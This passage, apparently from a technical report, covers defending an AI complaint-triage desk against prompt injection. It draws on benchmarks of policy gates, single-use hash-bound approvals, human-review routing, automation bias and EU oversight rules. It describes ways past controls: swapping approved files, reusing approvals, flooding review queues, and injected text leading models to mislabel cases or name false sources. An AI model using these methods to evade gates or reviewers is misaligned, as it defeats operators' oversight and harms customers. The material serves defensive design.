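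The check also fails if the desk misjudges an output's audience, for instance by forgetting that the speed of a reply can reveal a priority. The check doesn't protect the queue from wrong priorities, because a wrong priority can be safe to disclose.

### A benchmark for separate proposal, approval and execution

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how much a gate of this kind protects agents that run commands and change files on a computer. He used four components: a planner that proposes an action, a policy gate that rules on it, an executor that carries it out and an auditor that reviews the records. The gate can return "allow", "deny" or "ask a person".

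The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 attempts to get a dangerous action past the gate, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing calculated the attack success rate from 117 of the 122 attempts, because the other five could never have run. The table shows how the rate fell as he added controls.

| Design | Attack success rate (%) | Normal tasks refused (%) |
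|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3 | 0 |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6 | 0 |
| Full system of separate components | 30.8 | 0 |
| Full system inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7 | 11.1 |

The sandbox restricts which files a program can change, regardless of the gate's decision. It cuts the attack success rate from 30.8% to 7.7%, so an operator who installed only the gate would face about four times as many successful attacks as one who installed both.

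The sandbox also caused all the refusals of normal tasks. Its list of permitted folders differed from the gate's, so it blocked some tasks that the gate had allowed. A complaint desk could have the same problem if its gate approved a record type that the case's credential did not cover. With only six refusals in 54 tasks, the true rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

Jing also tested the prompt alone, telling three models to require approval before any dangerous action and then giving them 59 of the attempts to get past the gate. Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. These figures, like the 7.7%, count a request for confirmation as permission because a hijacked agent might approve its own request. They therefore overstate the danger when a person answers the request.

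These results need confirmation. The paper has a single author and was still awaiting review at the IEEE, an engineering association. All the tests ran on one Windows computer, and Jing modelled the sandbox's behaviour instead of running every case. When he ran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) succeeded, but his model had predicted none of those 5 successes. The close agreement between 7.7% and 7.6% is therefore partly luck.

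The complaint desk also has an easier task than Jing's gate. A dangerous command can be written in many ways, and a gate that inspects the text will miss some of them. The desk's triage proposals contain only values from short lists, which leave no room for a disguised command. A proposal can still contain the wrong value from a list, and the benchmark did not test that kind of error.

### Approvals for exact content that work only once

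Jing's tests of approvals apply more directly to the desk. In an early version of his system, the gate approved a description of an action but did not check the file that would carry it out. An attacker could get approval for a harmless file, replace it and run the replacement. Two of seven such attempts deleted a test file. Once the executor checked that the file still had exactly the approved content, the system blocked 90.3% of approval attacks, up from 61.3%.

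Another version, which did not limit each approval to a single use, blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. After Jing added that limit, it blocked every attempt.

The desk's refunds have both weaknesses if an approval says only "refund approved" for a case. Someone could change the amount after the approval, or the payment program could act on it several times. A safer approval works like this:

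1. The gate puts the case number, the customer, the amount and the full text of the reply into one record and computes its hash, a short value that changes if any character in the record changes.
2. The approver sees this exact record, and the approval stores the hash.
3. The payment program computes the hash again just before it acts, and refuses if the two values differ.
4. The payment program marks the approval as used and will not accept it again.

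Without step 4, an attacker who could trigger the same £200 approval three times would receive £600. The payment program should mark the approval as used before it pays. If it crashes between the two operations, the customer has to wait while an employee investigates, but the desk doesn't pay twice. Requiring an exact match is also inconvenient, because even correcting a spelling mistake in the reply requires a new approval.

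Jing found four programming errors in his system, all by testing it rather than by reviewing the design. One error made every request of two kinds fail, and the system recorded the failures as refusals, so it appeared in the summary figures to have become stricter. The desk should therefore test its gate with proposals that should pass as well as those that should fail, and check what actually happened to the case, the records and the money.

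His audit log also lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once, which matters at the desk's volume. Between 10% and 31% of entries were lost, depending on the number of processes. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses in his tests, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long.

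## Sending decisions to human reviewers

The complaint desk's policy gate can hold a proposed action until a person has checked it. This works only if the reviewer has time to read the case and can see the submitter's original text. The more cases the gate holds, the less time reviewers have for each, so the desk has to choose carefully which ones to hold.

### Which decisions to hold

Four kinds of decision at the desk merit a person's attention:

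- The desk cannot undo the action, and a mistake would do real harm. Paying a large refund or deleting a record qualifies. Sending a reply is also irreversible, but a wrong delivery date does little damage, so the gate can let routine replies through.
- The action shows data to people who could not see it before, such as a payment history going to a team that does not handle payments.
- The case involves a third party's records. A daughter who complains for her elderly father may have a right to see his account, but code usually can't tell.
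- Two independent readings disagree, for instance when the quarantined model reports that a parcel never arrived and the courier's record shows a signature.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from five countries advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They recommend that a person approve any action where an error would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of a network.

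Ordinary code has to apply the rules for human review, because injected text can lead a model to skip review. In Canale's tests, false explanations led models to close cases that were real attacks before any analyst saw them. The agencies likewise advise that designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide when an action needs approval.

The agencies also want agents to stop and call for a person in uncertain situations, which seems to hand the decision back to the model. The two recommendations are compatible if a model can add a review but never cancel one:

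hold = (a rule in the code applies) OR (the model asks for review)

An attacker who controls the model can make the second condition true, which wastes a reviewer's time. He cannot make the first one false.

Code can reliably decide which cases go to a human reviewer only if its rules don't depend on fields that the model wrote. A rule that holds every "safety" case for review fails if injected text leads the model to label a safety case "delivery". The amount of a refund, its recipient and the owner of a record come from the support desk's own systems, so rules based on them are harder to evade.

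Suppression is harder to detect, because assigning a low priority involves no payment or disclosure that could trigger a rule. The desk could hold for review any lowest-priority case that contains a word such as "gas" or "smoke". This would also catch complaints about gas bills, and a contractor who wants his own fault report buried can avoid those words.

### Agreement between two models

The desk could have two models read each complaint, accept their answer when they agree and send the complaint to a person when they don't. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, simulated this with 300 messages from patients to an online medical service. Each message needed one of four labels: self-care, a routine visit, urgent review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. The best of six language models,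 Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the four labels equal weight.

Zhou and Li then combined the models into five pairs. The models in a pair disagreed on 32% to 43% of the messages. When they agreed, the reliability of their answer depended heavily on the label.

| Label that both models chose | Messages, depending on the pair | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 47 to 75 | 91 to 98 |
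| Routine visit | 35 to 61 | 54 to 63 |
| Urgent review | 57 to 66 | 24 to 27 |
| Emergency care | 18 to 28 | 45 to 56 |

The prompt probably explains part of this pattern, because it instructed the models to choose the more serious of two neighbouring labels when unsure. Every pair agreed on urgent review for at least 57 messages, although only 37 of the 300 should have received that label. If both models choose self-care despite this instruction, the case is probably easy. Zhou and Li also point out that urgency often depends on details that patients leave out, such as whether a symptom is getting worse.

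They suggest that an operator might accept a self-care label when a pair agrees on it, with audits, while people continue to check every urgent and emergency label. This would save only a modest amount of reading. The most accurate pair agreed on self-care for 47 of the 300 messages and was wrong about one of them. The pair that agreed on self-care most often did so for 75 messages and was wrong about seven.

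The numbers are small, and two researchers set the correct labels without a clinician. They changed 38% of the labels another model had proposed, so many of the messages were evidently hard to classify. Most of the models were small, and newer ones may well do better. The best pair's score rose to 0.708 when Zhou and Li assumed that human reviewers were always right, so that score is an upper limit for such a system.

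The study also involved no attackers. An attacker who wanted to suppress a case would aim for the label that was most reliable in the study, and text that fools one model often fools another. The desk should therefore include these accepted cases in its random audits (see "Why a single-model pipeline can fail without notice").

Even the lowest disagreement rate in the study would send 3,200 of the desk's 10,000 daily submissions to human reviewers, so the desk has to limit review to disagreements with serious consequences, such as danger to life in one reading and the lowest priority in another. Where possible, it should use a company record as the second reading, because the submitter can't influence the record.

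### What the reviewer should see

Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel and the refund program proposes to pay him £64 (an invented case). The review screen could look like this:

| Item | What the screen shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The full original text | The submitter |
| Proposed action | Refund £64 for one order | The refund program |
| Recipient | The card that paid for the order | Payment record |
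| Amount | £64, the price of the order | Payment record |
| Reason | Parcel never arrived | The quarantined model's reading of the submission, unverified |
| Delivery | Delivered and signed for | Courier's record |

This screen immediately shows the reviewer that the reason for the refund is based on the submitter's claim and that the courier's record contradicts it. If the screen showed only "Refund recommended: missing parcel", the reviewer would have no basis for questioning the recommendation.

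The screen should display the submission as inert text, with links, images and formatting disabled. The reviewer also needs to see everything the model received, including text the submitter hid with white letters or special characters. Otherwise the reviewer may see only an ordinary complaint and not know why the model reacted strangely.

Inert text can still mislead a reviewer. For example, a submitter may imitate an internal note or claim that a manager has already approved the refund. Showing the submitter's text inside a labeled border that the text cannot alter helps the reviewer see who wrote it.

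Reviewers should see the exact action and its recipients, because a vague description can hide an attack. AppOmni recommended supervised execution for ServiceNow's agents, but an administrator asked to confirm "update ticket" would have little reason to refuse. The administrator might refuse if the screen showed that the update would copy a protected ticket into one an ordinary user could read. The approval should cover only that exact action and work only once, as described in "Turning model output into proposals that separate code checks and applies".

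The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents show where the key parts of a response came from. But a hijacked model could name a false source, so the desk's code should fill in the source column from its own log of where each value originated.

A summary written by the model that proposed an action cannot serve as evidence for that action, because an instruction that causes the model to request a false refund can also cause it to write a summary justifying the refund. The summary can still help a reviewer follow a long complaint if it appears below the original and is labeled as unverified.

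Customer records should stay out of the case file until the reviewer asks for them. The screen can list the types of record the model requested, each with a button to load it, and the database then checks the reviewer's own permission. This prevents an attacker from exposing someone's records to staff just by submitting a complaint. It also prevents the records from making a weak claim look already verified. The drawback is a short delay whenever the reviewer needs a record.

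### How often people catch a dangerous request

People who supervise automated systems tend to accept what the system proposes, a habit known as automation bias. Researchers documented it in aviation long before language models existed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

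The coding agent Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they examine larger decisions more closely, but they may also reject safe plans because they want something different.

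Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. An automatic classifier called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

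Having a person check the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the combined detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those, or about 5%. They were less likely to refuse these commands than dangerous commands in general.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, so their own projects were never at risk. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Reviewers at the complaint desk, whose main job is to look for bad proposals, may do better. If they did no better, they would stop only one or two of every ten hijacked proposals that the gate held for them.

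Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because the users in the two groups may have been doing different work and because another model graded the harm.

Many people turn off permission requests when they become tiresome. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and about 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Reviewers should therefore not have a button that approves all similar cases.

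Auto mode consults the user mainly when the classifier blocks an action and Claude cannot find a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

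The experiment did not compare different displays, so it doesn't show how much a better screen would have helped the testers. The complaint desk can measure this with a similar method. It can insert invented proposals with known errors into the review queue, randomly show each on either the old screen or the new one, and count how many the reviewers refuse. If they refuse 50% on the old screen and 70% on the new one, the desk would need about 93 invented proposals per screen for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At four a day across both screens, this would take about 47 days.

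Unlike the test submissions described earlier, these proposals have to reach the reviewers, so the programs that apply approved proposals must ignore any approval of them. The desk should also keep invented emergencies out of these proposals, because a reviewer might act on one.

### How a flood of cases affects the queue

Suppose the desk has six reviewers who each handle 40 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. (All figures in this example are invented.) Together they can handle 240 cases a day, fewer than the 300 assumed earlier, because they now read the original submission and check each proposed action. A normal load of 200 cases uses 83% of their capacity.

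An attacker who causes 100 unnecessary escalations a day raises the load to 300 cases a day, and the backlog then grows by 60 cases a day. After five days, 300 cases are waiting, which is more than a full day's work. If the attack then stops, the reviewers can clear only 40 cases of the backlog a day, so they need seven and a half days to catch up. The alarm on routing counts described earlier would go off on the first day, but the reviewers would still have to work through any backlog.

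Two more reviewers would be enough to handle this attack. The attacker could then send another 100 submissions with almost no effort, so the desk also needs rules about which cases wait.

**A quota per submitter** works if the attacker has few accounts. Suppose the 100 submissions come from ten customer accounts, and the desk puts only each account's first two escalated cases per day into the main queue. Twenty of the attacker's cases enter the queue, and the code groups the other 80 by account. If a reviewer can judge each group as a single case, the six reviewers have 200 + 20 + 10 = 230 cases that day, which they can handle.

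If the attacker uses 100 accounts, the quota has no effect. The desk also can't apply it to people who have not logged in, because a sender can forge someone else's email address and use up that person's quota. The desk must never discard cases over the quota, since a customer with a worsening gas leak may write several times.

Separate queues add no capacity, but they protect the most urgent cases. Suppose 30 of the 200 normal cases report danger to life, and the reviewers always take these first. If the attacker's 100 cases concern refunds, the reviewers still handle all 30 urgent reports immediately, and the 60 cases left over each day come from the ordinary queue.

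The attacker can also falsely report danger. The reviewers then handle 130 reports of danger and only 110 of the 170 ordinary cases, so 60 ordinary cases are again left over. But real emergencies may now have to wait too. The six reviewers together finish 30 cases an hour, so 100 false reports submitted at once would delay the next real one by about three hours and 20 minutes. The desk can limit this delay by putting reports from logged-in customers and anonymous reports in separate queues and alternating between them. A flood of anonymous reports would then take at most about half of the reviewers' time while logged-in customers were waiting.

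**Safe defaults** determine what happens while a case waits for review. A refund stays unpaid and a record stays unattached. Waiting is harmful when someone reports danger, so the code immediately sends a fixed message with the emergency number. No case should be approved just because nobody has looked at it for two days. Otherwise, an attacker could flood the queue and wait for his own refund to be approved.

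Some defaults also reduce the number of reviews. Suppose 50 of the 200 normal cases are requests for a reviewer to attach a record. If the default is to leave the record unattached, and the receiving team can look it up when needed, nobody has to review those requests. The normal load falls to 150, and the attack raises it to 250, so the backlog grows by only ten cases a day.

| Situation | Cases to review per day | Growth of backlog per day |
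|---|---|---|
| No attack | 200 | 0 |
| 100 needless escalations | 300 | 60 |
| With a quota, attacker has 10 accounts | 230 | 0 |
| With a quota, attacker has 100 accounts | 300 | 60 |
| With reports of danger first | 300 | 60, all ordinary cases |
| With safe defaults for records | 250 | 10 |
| With the quota and safe defaults, attacker has 10 accounts | 180 | 0 |

### What the EU and the agencies ask for

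The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. It applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The provider must design such a system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

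- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 requires people to approve individual decisions only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule. The article sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. Being aware of automation bias may not help reviewers much if they refuse as few dangerous requests as Anthropic's testers did.

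Organisations that use a high-risk system have their own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer with too many cases to handle arguably lacks that support.

The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. A desk that sorts complaints about parcels probably falls outside the high-risk category, but the operator of a gas network's desk would have to check more closely. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says classification depends on a system's purpose and actual use. It contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that routes insurance claims.

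The agencies' joint guidance is advice, not law, but it is more specific about approvals. The NSA (2026) announced it on April 30, 2026, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it the next day. The agencies also recommend that a person approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out. A person should review any request to delete logs or audit records before it goes ahead. The organisation should also state clearly who is responsible when the system causes harm.

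The guidance suggests requiring approval from several agents for decisions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. Approval from several agents is a doubtful safeguard when they all read the same submission, because the evidence on shared errors suggests they may make the same mistake. The guidance also advises using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out the desk's original triage model, which could open every customer account.

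### Whether review removes the gain

Human review uses up some of the time that automation saves. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests than non-users. Fewer interruptions for review may not explain the whole difference, because the most productive users may have been the first to adopt auto mode.

The six reviewers at the complaint desk work a combined 48 hours a day. The other checks assumed earlier add 20 hours for looking up records, 15 for held drafts, 10 for complaints that fit no category and five for random audits. The total is 98 hours, about a fifth of the 500 needed to read and sort every submission by hand. Some of this work would exist without the model, since a specialist has to deal with a gas leak however it is reported.

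The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

The objection is much stronger against a desk that reviews too many cases. If two models disagreed as often as Zhou and Li found and the desk held every case they disagreed on, its reviewers would receive about 3,200 to 4,270 cases a day. At 12 minutes each, these would take 640 to 854 hours, which is more than sorting everything by hand would take.
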